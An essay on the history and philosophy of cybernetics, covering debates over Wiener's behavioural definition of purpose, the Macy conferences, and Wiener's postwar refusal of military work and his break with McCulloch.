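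Taylor (1950), in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, examined the definitions one at a time. If behaviour is any change relative to the surroundings, then a static object behaves whenever the things around it move. The definition of a goal depends on the word "correlation", which the 1943 paper uses once and does not define. In ordinary usage, things correlate if they stand in some mutual relation, which makes the definition far too broad. A boulder that rolls off a cliff ends up in a definite spatial relation to the road below, but nobody thinks it was trying to get there. Taylor also doubted that an observer could identify the goal of any inanimate process without tacitly relying on some person's purpose.

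In *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, Rosenblueth and Wiener remarked that Taylor seemed to object emphatically to almost everything in their 1943 paper. They kept the behavioural approach but widened their classification. In 1943 they had treated purposeful behaviour as a kind of active behaviour. Now they accepted that passive behaviour could also be purposeful, and included a compass needle among their examples. This concession weakened their position, because a compass needle only swings and settles.

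In his rejoinder Taylor granted that the reply had cleared up some of the difficulties and that he should have offered his own conception of purpose. He now proposed that behaviour is purposeful if it results from a desire for something and a belief that the behaviour will help to bring it about. Neither has to be conscious. A man whose chair collapses under him believed that it would hold, even if he had never thought about it. Taylor added that an agent need not watch his own behaviour to find out what he is trying to do. He also noted that the philosopher Ralph Barton Perry had examined practically the same thesis in 1917, including the examples of the thermostat and the steam-engine governor.

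Taylor had much the stronger argument about the wording. But his own account either excludes the amoeba or stretches "belief" to cover it, and it does not help explain a tadpole growing into a frog. Wiener wanted a concept that applied to all these cases. Taylor showed that the 1943 definition did not supply one, but he did not show that no behavioural definition could.

### Jonas on having a purpose

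Hans Jonas, a German-born philosopher of biology, made a different objection in *A Critique of Cybernetics* (1953). He distinguished between serving a purpose and having one. A torpedo serves the purpose of the people who launched it but has none of its own. Feedback links its receptor to its motor, but Jonas argued that in an animal, appetite or emotion also stands between sensing and moving. An animal pursues food because it needs food. Its existence consists in a continual exchange of matter with its surroundings, and it dies if that exchange stops, whereas a torpedo can sit inactive in a storeroom and continue to exist.

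Jonas put too much weight on the origin of the torpedo's goal. An employee can take a goal from an employer and still have it, and animals owe many of their goals to natural selection. His point about need is a more serious problem for Wiener. Two systems might make identical corrections, even though one must succeed to survive and the other has nothing at stake. A study confined to input and output would put them in the same class. But need cannot be all there is to purpose, since people work at chess problems and crosswords that have no bearing on their survival.

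### Goals that are missed, and goals that are missing

The 1943 definition identifies a goal with a condition that the object reaches, but many purposeful acts never reach their goal. The cerebellar patient, for example, spills the water he is trying to drink. An unstable controller that over-corrects badly enough even ends every step further from its target, although it computes each correction from its distance to that target. Anyone who watched only its positions would conclude that its purpose was to get away from the target.

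The best reply is to define a goal by what a system would do over a range of circumstances, rather than by what it happens to achieve once. Gerd Sommerhoff developed this idea in *Analytical Biology* (1950) under the name of directive correlation. When a gunner tracks an aircraft, the aircraft's position determines both where the shell needs to go and where the gun points. Had the aircraft been somewhere else, the gun would have pointed somewhere else and still been on target. The gunner's behaviour is goal-directed because this match holds across many possible starting points, and it remains goal-directed even if a single shot misses.

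Ernest Nagel, the leading American philosopher of science of his generation, built on Sommerhoff's work and listed two marks of a goal-directed system. Plasticity means that the system can reach the goal by different routes and from different starting points. Persistence means that it adjusts to disturbances that would otherwise keep it from the goal. His stock example was the water content of the blood, which stays near 90 per cent. When a person drinks or sweats, the kidneys and muscles change the rates at which they remove or release water until the balance returns. (The physiology is simplified.)

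This deals with the unstable controller reasonably well, since the same device would settle at its target if its gain were turned down. It deals less well with faults. If a thermostat's thermometer reads five degrees too high, the room will stay at 15 degrees when the dial is set to 20, and the thermostat will return the room to 15 after an open window cools it. By Nagel's two marks, 15 degrees is the thermostat's goal, even though its owner would call the thermostat broken.

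An animal can pursue a goal that does not exist. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, gives the example of a salmon heading for the stream where it hatched after the stream has dried up. No signals can come from a stream that no longer exists, so feedback from the goal cannot make the journey goal-directed. The American philosopher Israel Scheffler called this the difficulty of the missing goal-object in 1959, using the example of a cat crouching at an empty mousehole.

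A defender of feedback can answer that an organism controls what it perceives, not the outside object. Yin's *Restoring Purpose in Behavior* describes organisms as collections of negative feedback systems that control their own perceptual inputs. On that view, the salmon is trying to match what it smells to a remembered smell, and it can succeed or fail whether or not the stream is still running. That seems right for the salmon, but it doesn't explain an explorer's search for the fountain of youth, because he has never perceived anything like it. He has only a description in his head, so the defence becomes a theory of what goes on inside him rather than a theory of feedback.

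### Which effect is the goal?

A working thermostat keeps both the air and the thermometer at 20 degrees, uses gas and pleases the tenants. An experiment can sometimes separate these effects. If someone warms the thermometer with a lamp so that it stays five degrees hotter than the room, the heating will cut back until the thermometer reads 20 and the air is at 15. The thermostat was controlling the temperature of the thermometer, and the temperature of the room had only been following it.

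Biologists can do the same with animals. Okasha takes an example from the philosopher Larry Wright, about freshwater plankton that move up and down in the water each day. Experiments with artificial light show that the plankton are keeping the brightness around them roughly constant. Wright thought the benefit to them was a steady oxygen supply, while Okasha thinks escape from predators is more likely. So a behaviour's goal can differ from its biological function.

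This is a success for the feedback account, because it turns a question about purpose into a test with a definite result. But the test always identifies the variable nearest the sensor as the goal. For the acoustic torpedo, the goal is to head toward the loudest sound, and a noisy decoy satisfies it as completely as a ship does. Anyone who says that the torpedo hit the wrong target is judging it by the navy's goal of hitting ships, which is not part of the feedback loop.

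### Pendulums and marbles

Push a pendulum aside and it returns to the bottom of its swing, from any direction and however often the wind disturbs it. It is plastic and persistent, and nobody believes that it has a goal. The resemblance to a servomechanism can be exact. For small displacements *x* and speed *v*, a damped pendulum obeys

acceleration = −*ax* − *bv*,

where gravity and the pendulum's length fix *a*, and friction fixes *b*. An engineer who builds a motorised arm that corrects its position in proportion to the error, with some damping, gets the same equation. Records of the two movements could be indistinguishable.

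Nagel tried to exclude systems such as the simple pendulum by requiring that the variables governing a goal-directed system be independent of one another. Bedau, in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, tests six versions of this idea and related ones, and finds a counterexample to each. Requiring two independent variables excludes the simple pendulum but admits one that hangs from a rubber band, whose length changes with the temperature. Requiring two independent restoring forces excludes the rubber-band pendulum but admits a steel bob swinging over a magnet. Requiring the two forces to be coordinated as well excludes the magnetic pendulum, but it also wrongly excludes the regulation of water in the blood, because the kidneys and the muscles each respond to the blood and not to each other.

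Nagel's last proposal was that in a goal-directed system, the balance between disturbance and correction must come from how the system is put together, not from the laws of nature alone. A Watt governor meets this condition because its arms have no effect on the engine's speed once it is disconnected. Bedau replies that a marble resting in a bowl meets it too, since the marble will no longer return to the bottom if the bowl is smashed. He also does not think that adding complexity helps. He imagines two coupled pendulums with an electromagnet, a generator at a distant waterfall, and a rubber band that responds to traffic on the Golden Gate Bridge, and concludes that this system still has no goal.

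The 1943 paper contains a defence that Bedau does not discuss. It separates active from passive behaviour before the question of purpose arises, and this excludes the pendulum, whose behaviour is passive because a push or a gust supplies all the energy with which the bob swings back. Rosenblueth and Wiener abandoned this defence in 1950, when they counted the compass needle as purposeful. The defence was too strict in any case, because a soaring bird also counts as passive, and a hawk that soars to find prey surely has a goal.

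One might instead require a separate signal that measures the error and controls the correction. A thermostat has such a signal in its thermometer reading, which a nearby lamp can make wrong. This condition excludes a marble in a bowl, which has nothing corresponding to the thermometer, and all of Bedau's simpler pendulums. But nature also has feedback loops with several distinct steps and no purpose. When the Earth's climate warms, rocks weather faster, which removes carbon dioxide from the air and cools the planet again over hundreds of thousands of years. Any engineer would call this negative feedback, but few people would say that the Earth is trying to keep its temperature steady.

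Bedau argues that a pendulum is not goal-directed because its return to rest benefits nobody. He supports this with the example of a marble in a bowl, which could serve as an animal's organ of balance or as an instrument for testing whether a table is steady. The marble rolls just as it did before, but it now has a function and belongs to a goal-directed system because the animal or the user benefits. Bedau counts something as good for a creature only if the creature has interests of its own. On this view, water is good for a plant but not for the whirlpool in a draining bath, even though the whirlpool cannot last without it.

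The argument explains the pattern in the examples better than any of the six conditions, and it comes close to what Jonas had said about need. But requiring every goal to be beneficial looks too strong. A smoker who crosses town for cigarettes is pursuing a goal, though a doctor would see no benefit in it. Bedau could answer that goal-seeking has to benefit the smoker only in general, not on each occasion, or that satisfying a desire is itself a benefit. The second answer uses desire to explain what value was supposed to explain, which is Taylor's position again. However, Bedau claims only that value is part of what the pendulum lacks, and the smoker example does not refute that.

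### Inside, outside, or in the eye of the observer

Okasha questions whether goal-directed processes form a natural kind, as nearly everyone in this debate assumed. The usual examples include limb regeneration in salamanders, salmon migration and the writing of articles, and a biologist who knows how one of these works learns nothing about the others. People also have a well-documented tendency to see intention where there is none. The processes may have little in common except that they seem purposeful to human observers. Persistence toward a goal does not even describe human behavior very well, since people often give up halfway.

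Okasha thinks that a system's behaviour falls far short of determining its goal, and that philosophers should stop trying to infer the goal from behaviour alone. If goal-directed processes do share something, he thinks the best candidate is an inner state that represents the goal and helps to produce the behaviour. The system might compare this state with its actual condition and act on the difference, much as in the TOTE unit (test, operate, test, exit) that psychologists proposed in 1960. Okasha prefers this account to that of the biologist Ernst Mayr, for whom a goal-directed process is one that follows an evolved program. He objects that genes respond too much to their surroundings to work as a fixed set of instructions.

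Representation explains the cases of the dried-up stream and the fountain of youth, and experimenters can test for it. Okasha describes a test by the psychologist Anthony Dickinson. A rat learns to press a lever for a reward, and the experimenter then uses conditioning to make the reward unattractive. If the rat keeps pressing, the pressing was a habit. If it stops, the value of the outcome was guiding its behavior. Such tests matter because behavior can look planned when it isn't. *Portia* spiders make long detours around obstacles to reach their prey, losing sight of it on the way, but experiments show that they follow a simple rule about horizontal lines in their field of view.

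Representation does not obviously cover homeostasis, from which cybernetics drew so much. In Nagel's example, the kidneys respond to the state of the blood, and nothing requires them to compare it with a stored figure of 90 per cent. If inner representations turn out to pick out a different set of processes from the traditional one, Okasha would conclude that the traditional set was never a natural kind.

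Since 2012 the biologist Daniel McShea has argued that direction comes from outside, from a larger structure or field that surrounds the moving thing. A bacterium climbing toward food can wander off course and recover because the chemical gradient is still there wherever it ends up. This explains persistence well, and it applies equally to a torpedo in a field of sound. But it also seems to count the marble as goal-directed, at least as a minimal case, since a bowl surrounds and directs a marble in much the same way. The metaphysician Matthew Tugby, in *Teleology* (2024), gives up on reducing goals to anything else. He grounds many of them in powers, which are properties directed by their nature toward some effect, as fragility is toward breaking. A power can be directed toward an effect that never happens, so missing goals cause no difficulty. But fragile glasses do not aim to break, so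 Tugby needs a further principle to determine which powers amount to goals.

Despite these objections, feedback theory still explains how a system pursues a goal. Given a variable and a value at which to hold it, Wiener's mathematics shows how present errors can steer a system toward a state it has not yet reached, how fast it will get there, and when it will overshoot and start to oscillate. The variable and the value have to come from outside the mathematics. An engineer chose them for a torpedo, natural selection and early experience set them for the salmon, and a person can reconsider them, which no servomechanism of 1943 could do.

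## What did the Macy conferences agree on?

The scientists at the Macy conferences agreed that feedback and information were useful ideas in nearly all their fields. They never agreed on whether the brain works like a digital computer, whether a theory of information can leave out meaning, or how much feedback explains about a society. The group met ten times between March 1946 and April 1953, and Wiener stopped attending after the seventh meeting.

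### From Princeton to the Beekman Hotel

The forerunner of the Macy conferences was a two-day meeting at Princeton in January 1945. Wiener, von Neumann and Howard Aiken, who had designed a large computer at Harvard, invited a few engineers, mathematicians and physiologists to form what they called the Teleological Society. In his book, Wiener misdated the meeting to the winter of 1943–44. Von Neumann spoke about computing machines and Wiener about communication engineering. The next day, McCulloch and the neurophysiologist Rafael Lorente de Nó described the organisation of the brain. Wiener wrote to Rosenblueth afterwards that the engineering and the neurology were essentially one subject. The society did not last, but the first Macy meeting opened fourteen months later with talks by von Neumann on computers and Lorente de Nó on nerves.

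The Josiah Macy Jr. Foundation, which supported medical research, paid for the new series. Frank Fremont-Smith, who organised the meetings, hoped they would help to unify the sciences. McCulloch chaired all ten, nine of them at the Beekman Hotel in New York and the last in Princeton. The American Society for Cybernetics' *Summary*, which draws on the historians Steve Heims and Jean-Pierre Dupuy, lists 21 members in the original core group. Besides the mathematicians and physiologists, they included the anthropologists Mead and Bateson, the psychologists Kurt Lewin, Heinrich Klüver and Molly Harrower, the psychiatrist Lawrence Kubie and the sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld. The group had no economist or political scientist, although Wiener and von Neumann told the first meeting that their theories would be useful in both fields.

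Speakers rarely got through a paper without interruption. McCulloch watched people's faces and gave the floor to whoever seemed to disagree, because he thought this kept everyone alert.

Nobody published proceedings of the first five meetings. The surviving records are mostly a summary of the first three that McCulloch circulated, fragmentary recordings, and notes Mead took in a private shorthand nobody else can read. In 1949 the group made a newcomer, the Austrian physicist Heinz von Foerster, editor of its proceedings, supposedly so that he could practise his English. He found the title of the series ("Circular Causal and Feedback Mechanisms in Biological and Social Systems") too long and proposed calling it "Cybernetics". The members agreed enthusiastically, and Wiener left the room to hide his tears. Von Foerster's volumes cover the last five meetings, but the final volume contains only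 the papers. His assistant editor, Hans-Lukas Teuber, thought the 1953 discussion so empty that he threatened to resign if anyone printed it.

### Neurons as switches

The group had two theories to work with: feedback control, and the nerve cell model that McCulloch and Pitts published in 1943, which describes what a network of cells can compute.

In the model, time advances in equal steps, and at each step a neuron either fires or does not. Every neuron has a threshold, θ. It fires at step *t* + 1 if, at step *t*,

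- at least θ of its excitatory inputs fired, and
- none of its inhibitory inputs fired.

The historian Abraham describes how this on-off behaviour let McCulloch and Pitts match each neuron to a proposition that is either true or false. With two excitatory inputs, A and B, a threshold of 2 gives "A and B", and a threshold of 1 gives "A or B". If B is inhibitory instead, a threshold of 1 gives "A and not B".

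McCulloch and Pitts illustrated the model with a familiar illusion. A cold object that touches the skin for a moment can feel hot, while one held there longer feels cold. Four neurons and two receptors are enough to reproduce this:

| Neuron | Threshold | Excited by | Inhibited by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relay | 1 | cold receptor | none |
| Off-detector | 1 | relay | cold receptor |
| "Cold" | 2 | cold receptor, relay | none |
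| "Hot" | 1 | heat receptor, off-detector | none |

Suppose the touch is so short that the cold receptor fires only at step 1. The relay fires at step 2. By then the receptor is silent, so the off-detector fires at step 3 and "hot" at step 4. "Cold" never fires, because it needs the receptor and the relay to fire at the same step. If the object stays on the skin, receptor and relay fire together from step 2, "cold" fires from step 3, and the receptor keeps the off-detector quiet. (When the object is finally removed, the off-detector fires and the network signals a moment of heat, so the imitation is imperfect.)

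McCulloch later explained in *Anastomotic Nets Combating Noise* that he and Pitts had made inhibition absolute for simplicity. They wanted only to prove that such networks could compute any number that a Turing machine, Alan Turing's idealised computer, could compute with a finite tape. Proving that a network of switches could do this is not evidence that the brain is such a network.

The two theories had loops in common. Neurons that excite one another in a ring can keep a signal circulating, and McCulloch and Pitts suggested this as a mechanism for short-lived memories. They thought such rings were logically sufficient to explain all memory, but that this explanation was physiologically improbable.

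### Von Neumann's letter

In November 1946, a month after the second meeting, von Neumann wrote to Wiener that they had probably been wrong to start with the human brain, "the most complicated object under the sun", in trying to understand automata in general. He thought the success of McCulloch and Pitts had made matters worse. Their theorem showed that some network can produce any behaviour that anyone can describe exactly, so an investigator who knows what a brain does can infer very little about how its neurons are connected. Finding out would require studying the brain at the level of cells, and the available instruments were far too crude.

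This was an objection to studying the brain as a black box, as tests of I.Q., reaction time and reflexes do. Von Neumann proposed starting with something much simpler, a virus such as the bacteriophage, which infects bacteria and reproduces itself. He hoped scientists could come to understand it as completely as an engineer understands the drawings of a machine.

He then pressed the group to invite a geneticist. Max Delbrück, a leader of bacteriophage research, came to the fifth meeting in 1948, whose first day was devoted to language. He never returned, and in the 1960s he told Heims that the meeting had been "vacuous in the extreme and positively inane". Von Neumann missed the sixth meeting and dropped out before the eighth. The group went on talking mainly about brains and people, while Delbrück and other bacteriophage researchers helped to found molecular biology. Their success gives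 some support to von Neumann's choice of what to study, though he underestimated how much chemistry it would take to understand a virus.

### What the chairman counted as agreed

McCulloch, the chairman, presented *Summary of the Points of Agreement Reached in the Previous Nine Conferences* at the tenth meeting. He said that "our consensus has never been unanimous," except on the tautologies of theory and on facts that one member had personally observed. The most notable agreement, he said, was that the members had got to know one another better and learned to fight fair.

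McCulloch's report overstates the agreement, while the transcripts exaggerate the quarrels, because he had called on the dissenters and those who agreed often said nothing. In the report he claimed only that a majority was "of one mind", as far as its members understood the evidence, and he admitted that readers would find more consensus there than in the published volumes.

Most of the points the members agreed on were definitions or general principles. They adopted the engineers' account of feedback, including the danger of delay, and accepted that several loops, each stable alone, can be unstable together. McCulloch credited these ideas with guiding experiments on posture and movement, including the work on clonus. But the circuits in the nervous system turned out to be too non-linear for the standard mathematics of feedback to apply in any simple way.

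They also came to agree that feedback depends on the information a signal carries, not on its energy. A thermostat can control a furnace with a tiny current, but only if the signal reflects the actual temperature. This counted against Kubie, who described neurosis in Freud's language of psychic energy, although he had also suggested that every neurosis had at its core a process repeating in a closed loop. At one meeting, the members were so tired of far-fetched uses of feedback that they agreed to try not to mention it again until they went home.

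### Is the brain digital?

A digital device, such as an abacus, represents a number by parts that each rest in one of a few stable states, while an analogue device, such as a slide rule, represents it by the size of a continuous quantity. The errors of an analogue device tend to be small, but its precision depends on how well it was made. A digital device can go wrong in any decimal place, so its errors can be large, but its builder can always add another place with the same effort as the last.

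McCulloch and Pitts treated the brain as digital. In *Why the Mind Is in the Head*, McCulloch called the nervous system "par excellence a logical machine". Ralph Gerard, a physiologist from Chicago, had told the first meeting that the brain's operations were much more analogue than digital. In October 1947 the psychologist Wolfgang Köhler presented a different continuous theory to the group, in which perception depends on fields that extend across the cortex. McCulloch and Pitts attacked it for lacking evidence, and Harrower was so upset by Köhler's reception that she threatened to resign.

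Gerard raised the issue again in 1950, four years after the argument began, and Bateson asked for a clear distinction between the two terms. Klüver thought that Köhler's fields and McCulloch's switches were both too abstract to explain how an animal sees. Von Neumann had sent a message arguing that if each neuron is only a switch, the brain has too few of them to account for human abilities, but Pitts found a mistake in the calculation.

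The group never settled the dispute, although McCulloch's report listed among the agreed points that neurons could handle the amount of information passing through them only by acting discretely. That was his own side's position, and Gerard had spent years disputing it. At the same final meeting, McCulloch acknowledged strong arguments against the theory he and Pitts had built to explain how people recognise a shape at any size or a chord in any key. He later accepted that physiologists had found spontaneously active neurons, which the 1943 rule does not allow, in most parts of the mammalian nervous system. *Introduction to Volume I*, a preface to his collected works, calls the theory "certainly wrong" but compares it to Niels Bohr's mistaken model of the atom, which led to a better one.

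### Can information do without meaning?

Shannon's theory measures information by how many alternatives a message rules out and how likely each one was. If "yes" and "no" are equally likely, the answer "yes" carries one bit, whether the question was about lunch or a cancer test. At the 1950 meeting, Shannon applied the theory to the redundancy of printed English, much of which a reader can guess from the preceding text.

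The British physicist Donald MacKay argued in 1951 that a theory of information should also cover meaning. He held that a message's meaning depends on how it changes the receiver's state, and that this state depends on what the receiver already knows. Two answers of "yes" can carry the same amount of information in Shannon's sense even when only one is likely to change somebody's life.

Shannon's measure had the practical advantage that engineers could calculate it from the frequencies of symbols. McCulloch estimated that speech conveys at most about ten bits a second, although reproducing the sound so well that nobody can tell the difference takes about a thousand. Some of the rest surely matters to listeners, who can hear when a speaker is frightened, and the 1950 discussion of speech had turned to emotional tone. Those who wanted to study signals without their content generally got their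 way, according to the American Society for Cybernetics, but they did not refute MacKay. McCulloch ended his report by hoping that members would use the phrase "quantity of information" very sparingly.

The same division appeared when Herbert Birch, who studied animal communication, distinguished interaction from "true communication", which involves anticipation and intention. Rosenblueth and Bigelow objected that these were vague mental notions, which was consistent with the 1943 paper they had written with Wiener. Yet a year later Bigelow and Pitts demanded to know in what sense the homeostat, a self-stabilising machine built by the English psychiatrist Ross Ashby, could be said to learn.

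### Feedback in society

The social scientists had many examples. Anthropologists described isolated communities that stayed stable through interlocking rules about kinship, forms of address, praise, bullying and eating. Others applied feedback to market fluctuations, arms races and how banter between boys turns into a fight. In September 1946 Bateson ran a separate meeting to introduce the subject to sociologists, including Talcott Parsons and Robert Merton.

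Wiener told the group that one could look for causes in such circular systems by checking whether changes in one series of measurements regularly come before changes in another. But he doubted, there and in his book, that records of human behaviour were long enough for this, and nobody offered a social data set that was. The members lacked adequate data even on chickens. They wanted to know how often a pecking order contains a circle, in which A pecks B, B pecks C and C pecks A, but found that no one had counted enough coops.

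McCulloch thought that preferences could be circular too, and that six neurons were enough to produce an animal that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. He said that random wiring would produce such an animal half the time. Tossing a coin for each of the three preferences gives a circle in only two cases out of eight, so his figure must rest on another assumption about the wiring. The idea still had consequences for social science. When the statistician Leonard Savage presented his theory of decisions in 1951, McCulloch objected that a single scale of utility often cannot represent what people want. Circular preferences would be an example.

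Some of the sharpest warnings came from the natural scientists. In 1952 Bigelow told the social scientists that they were too fascinated by mathematics. Gerard had complained in 1950 about publicity and overconfidence, after *Time* and other magazines took up the subject. McCarty (2022), in *the slippery cliff*, quotes his remark that the group had begun in an "as if" spirit and then, rather suddenly, "began to talk in an »is« idiom." The ideas were much the same, he said, but members now presented them as facts. Because the members were experts in different fields, they could not tell each other's findings from guesses unless the speaker labelled them. This was a fair criticism of the social applications, since the members had shown that they could describe a ritual or an arms race as a feedback loop, but not that the description predicted anything.

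### Three historians

Heims, in *The Cybernetics Group* (1991), treats the meetings as an episode in postwar American social science, in which psychologists and anthropologists encountered the prestige and mechanical models of the natural sciences. Dupuy, in *The Mechanization of the Mind* (2000), treats them as the beginning of cognitive science, whose practitioners later preferred to forget where it came from. Kline is more interested in the rival meanings people gave to "cybernetics" and "information", and follows those arguments well beyond the conferences.

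Dupuy also sorted the discussions by topic. He counted 17 on the logic machine as a model of brain and computer, 11 on human and social communication, 7 on analogies between organisms and machines, 7 on neurosis and mental illness, and no more than 5 on robots. The largest group fits his own interpretation, but he chose the categories, and the discussions of communication and neurosis total 18, which fits Heims's interpretation just as well.

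The group did not produce a common theory, and none of the three interpretations requires that it did. Its influence on individual members is easier to document. Alex Bavelas, a psychologist who studied small groups, arrived in 1948 as a follower of Lewin. By 1951 he was presenting experiments on how messages pass between the members of a group, using concepts closer to Shannon's than to Lewin's. Umpleby (2008), in *A Short History of Cybernetics in the United States*, quotes Mead's later complaint that "the whole thing fragmented", but suggests that perhaps it had never come together, since the participants stayed in their home disciplines. Bavelas fits that description, because he took the new concepts back to social psychology.

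## Did Wiener's refusal of military money weaken the movement?

Wiener's refusal to do military work after the war kept him out of building computers, but it probably did not leave cybernetics short of money. Military agencies kept funding closely related research, much of it at MIT, and the Rockefeller Foundation supported his work with Rosenblueth. His break with McCulloch's group in 1951 did more direct harm, because it cut him off from brain researchers who had come to MIT to work with him.

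### The letter to Boeing

In October 1945, two months after the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, Wiener wrote to Giorgio de Santillana, a historian of science at MIT. He said he had seriously considered giving up research, because he knew no way to publish without his inventions reaching the wrong hands. He decided against it. In *I Am a Mathematician*, the second volume of his memoirs, Wiener (1956) wrote that his ideas "belonged to the times rather than to myself". He thought other people would soon have had them anyway, perhaps with less thought for the dangers.

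About a year later, an engineer working on guided missiles asked for a copy of a paper Wiener had written for the NDRC. The engineer was at Boeing, according to *Norbert Wiener’s politics and the history of cybernetics* (Triclot, 2006). Wiener refused, and a colleague with a flair for journalism suggested sending his reply to the *Atlantic Monthly*, which printed it in January 1947.

In that letter, *A Scientist Rebels* (Wiener, 1947), he told the engineer to request the paper from the government, which owned it. He argued that Hiroshima and Nagasaki had shown that handing over scientific information was not necessarily innocent. He believed that spreading information about a weapon made it practically certain that somebody would use the weapon, and that the scientists who built the atomic bomb had ended up giving unlimited power to the people they least trusted with it. He also thought that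 wartime secrecy, if continued in peacetime, would make scientists irresponsible and eventually kill science.

His claim about missiles was weaker. He wrote that their only practical use was to kill foreign civilians indiscriminately and that they gave no protection to civilians at home. But guided missiles can also shoot down bombers, which he had tried to help gunners do under his wartime contract.

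In the letter, Wiener promised only not to publish work that might do damage "in the hands of irresponsible militarists"; he did not mention money. That August, he argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the armed services were not fit to dispense money for science and education. He complained in his 1948 sequel to the letter, "A Rebellious Scientist After Two Years", that independent scientists were turning into the irresponsible employees of a science factory even faster than he had expected.

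Wiener refused military money partly because he objected to the quality of the research. In a later talk at Wabash College in Indiana, covered in Time's *The Danger of Importance*, he said the rush to develop radar and the bomb had drawn in every available young man, including many who were not yet ready to work freely on their own.

### A line through his name

Wiener soon had to act on the letter. A former MIT colleague had recommended him, without asking him, to head or advise a computing project in California. The Bureau of Standards was to run it, but Wiener expected the military to use all of the project's capacity for years. He declined because of the project's purpose, the secrecy and the police inquiry into his opinions. He admitted he would probably have declined anyway, since he did not see himself as an administrator.

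Wiener had also agreed to speak at a symposium on computing machines that Howard Aiken was organising at Harvard with the Navy. Having rejected one military connection, he felt he could not accept another, and about two weeks before the meeting he asked Aiken to release him. He thought there was time to take his name off the list of speakers, but Aiken crossed it out on the printed programmes instead. Reporters asked Wiener whether this had anything to do with the *Atlantic* letter, and he said it had. Aiken concluded that Wiener had plotted to discredit him.

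That is Wiener's version, and his memory for dates was poor. He places the letter and the quarrel before Hiroshima, although the letter refers to the bombing and the symposium met on 7–10 January 1947. Few of his colleagues followed his example. *A Symposium of Large Scale Digital Calculating Machinery* (1947), a report on the meeting, puts attendance at 336. More than twenty came from MIT, including Harold Hazen, who had proposed studying the gunner as a servo. Bigelow came from Princeton, where he was building von Neumann's computer.

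### What other scientists thought

The editor of the *Atlantic* described Wiener's indignation as typical of many American scientists who had served during the war. Steve Heims, in his introduction to a 1989 reprint of Wiener's *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950), says that Wiener's views, and especially his open refusal of military work, offended or embarrassed most of his colleagues. They considered him at best an eccentric who need not be taken seriously outside mathematics. Albert Einstein thought Wiener's attitude exemplary, but they dismissed Einstein too, as politically naive.

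The two descriptions are compatible because opposition to the arms race was fairly common among scientists, but refusing to do military work was much rarer. Triclot notes that, on the arms race, Wiener shared the core of the position held by the Federation of American Scientists, which veterans of the bomb project had founded.

Critics also attacked his logic. James Fenwick, a columnist for the American socialist paper *Labor Action*, called the refusal honourable but conceded in *Pure Science* (1947) that people with lower moral standards and more consistent reasoning had successfully attacked it. Wiener had admitted in the letter that the engineer could get the paper elsewhere with enough effort, and that his own protest was therefore only a formality. Shortly before, he had also lectured on prediction theory at Princeton, knowing that the material had military uses and counting on its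 abstractness and his colleagues' inertia to delay them. In 1949 his wartime monograph on prediction went on public sale, so missile designers could buy it.

Wiener's refusal could not keep the mathematics from the military, but it did draw attention to the issue. He later warned union leaders and managers about automatic factories, and in 1960 he also warned about the purposes people give to machines. He and Walter Reuther, the head of the automobile workers' union, considered setting up a permanent council of scientists and trade unionists, but they never did.

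### What he gave up, and who still paid

Wiener mainly gave up work on computing. In 1940 he had written a detailed memorandum on why computers should be digital, but after the war most of the money for building them came from the armed forces or agencies close to them. Triclot argues that the refusal moved him out of this field and into more humanitarian work, such as artificial limbs. In a passage of *Cybernetics* since reprinted as *The Dilemma of a Scientist in the Age of Cybernetics*, Wiener also urged others who shared his worries to confine their efforts to fields such as physiology and psychology, as far as possible from war and exploitation.

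Some of the work he chose did suffer. He and Jerome Wiesner of MIT's electronics laboratory tried to turn sounds into patterns of pressure on the skin so that deaf people could follow speech by touch. They made promising progress but never settled on a design. He also proposed an iron lung that paralysed patients could control through electrical signals from their surviving breathing muscles. By the mid-1950s, no one had yet organised the group of physiologists, physicians and engineers it needed. This is the best evidence that the refusal hindered his work, although Wiener blamed the lack of a team and did not mention a lack of funds.

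Wiener's work in physiology was better supported. Warren Weaver, who had headed the fire-control section that oversaw the predictor, was back at the Rockefeller Foundation and enthusiastic about what might follow from Wiener's prediction theory. Robert Morison, on the foundation's biological side, was a close friend of Rosenblueth. Together they approved a five-year exchange between Wiener and Rosenblueth, which MIT and the National Institute of Cardiology in Mexico City also backed. Lack of money had not ended the arrangement by the time Wiener wrote his memoir, when Rosenblueth still had half a year of the original plan to spend in Boston. Their working hours were a more obvious obstacle, since Wiener worked best on waking and flagged by two in the afternoon, while Rosenblueth got going at three or four and continued past midnight.

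Wiener's personal finances were shakier. In 1947 he had no savings and his expenses were rising. He wrote *Cybernetics* partly to get out of what he called a financial hole, and it got him out. He turned down engineering consulting mainly because companies wanted his name more than his ideas and their questions exhausted him.

Wiener did not refuse all government money either. In 1951 he lectured in Paris as a Fulbright fellow, under a program run by the United States government. Heims says that he avoided funds that might compromise his independence. This is more accurate than the physicist Freeman Dyson's claim, in The New York Review of Books in 2005, that Wiener resolved after Hiroshima to have nothing to do with government or industry. Even avoiding only those funds was hard at MIT. The electronics laboratory where he worked with Wiesner got most of its support from the armed services,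 so military money helped to pay for his workplace, even if it did not pay him.

### The break with McCulloch

McCulloch moved from Illinois to MIT to work with Wiener, and a group of younger men gathered around him, including Pitts and the neurophysiologist Jerome Lettvin. They planned to find out how feedback theory applied to living neurons and brains. In 1951 Wiener sent MIT's president an angry letter cutting all ties with the group. He never worked with them again, and according to Dyson, McCulloch never learned why.

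The best-known explanation comes from a 2005 biography by Flo Conway and Jim Siegelman. They report that Wiener's wife, Margaret, told him over dinner in Mexico that members of the group had seduced their daughter Barbara years earlier, when she was a teenager staying at McCulloch's house. Lettvin said this was a lie. In his review of the biography, *Dark Hero of the Information Age*, Brown (2006) finds the case against Margaret compelling. He repeats the biographers' view that she hated McCulloch for his drinking, liberal politics and freewheeling life, and feared that his company would worsen her husband's depressions.

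Dyson is more cautious. The only evidence that Margaret made the accusation is Rosenblueth's account, which he gave to Lettvin and others ten years later. Rosenblueth died in 1970, Margaret never spoke to the biographers, and her daughters, who supplied many of the family papers, had been estranged from her. Dyson thinks it possible but unlikely that Rosenblueth had a reason to invent the story. Lettvin was not a neutral witness either, since he belonged to the accused group.

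Wiener's memoir supports this account of the circumstances, but not the accusation itself. He went to Mexico in 1951 almost as soon as he got back from Europe, where overwork had put him in hospital in Geneva, and stayed until January 1952. He had also been writing about his childhood, which put him under tremendous emotional strain. The accusation would have reached him when he was least able to judge it calmly. His state of mind may therefore explain why his reaction was so violent, even if Margaret's words explain its target. None of these accounts involves military funding.

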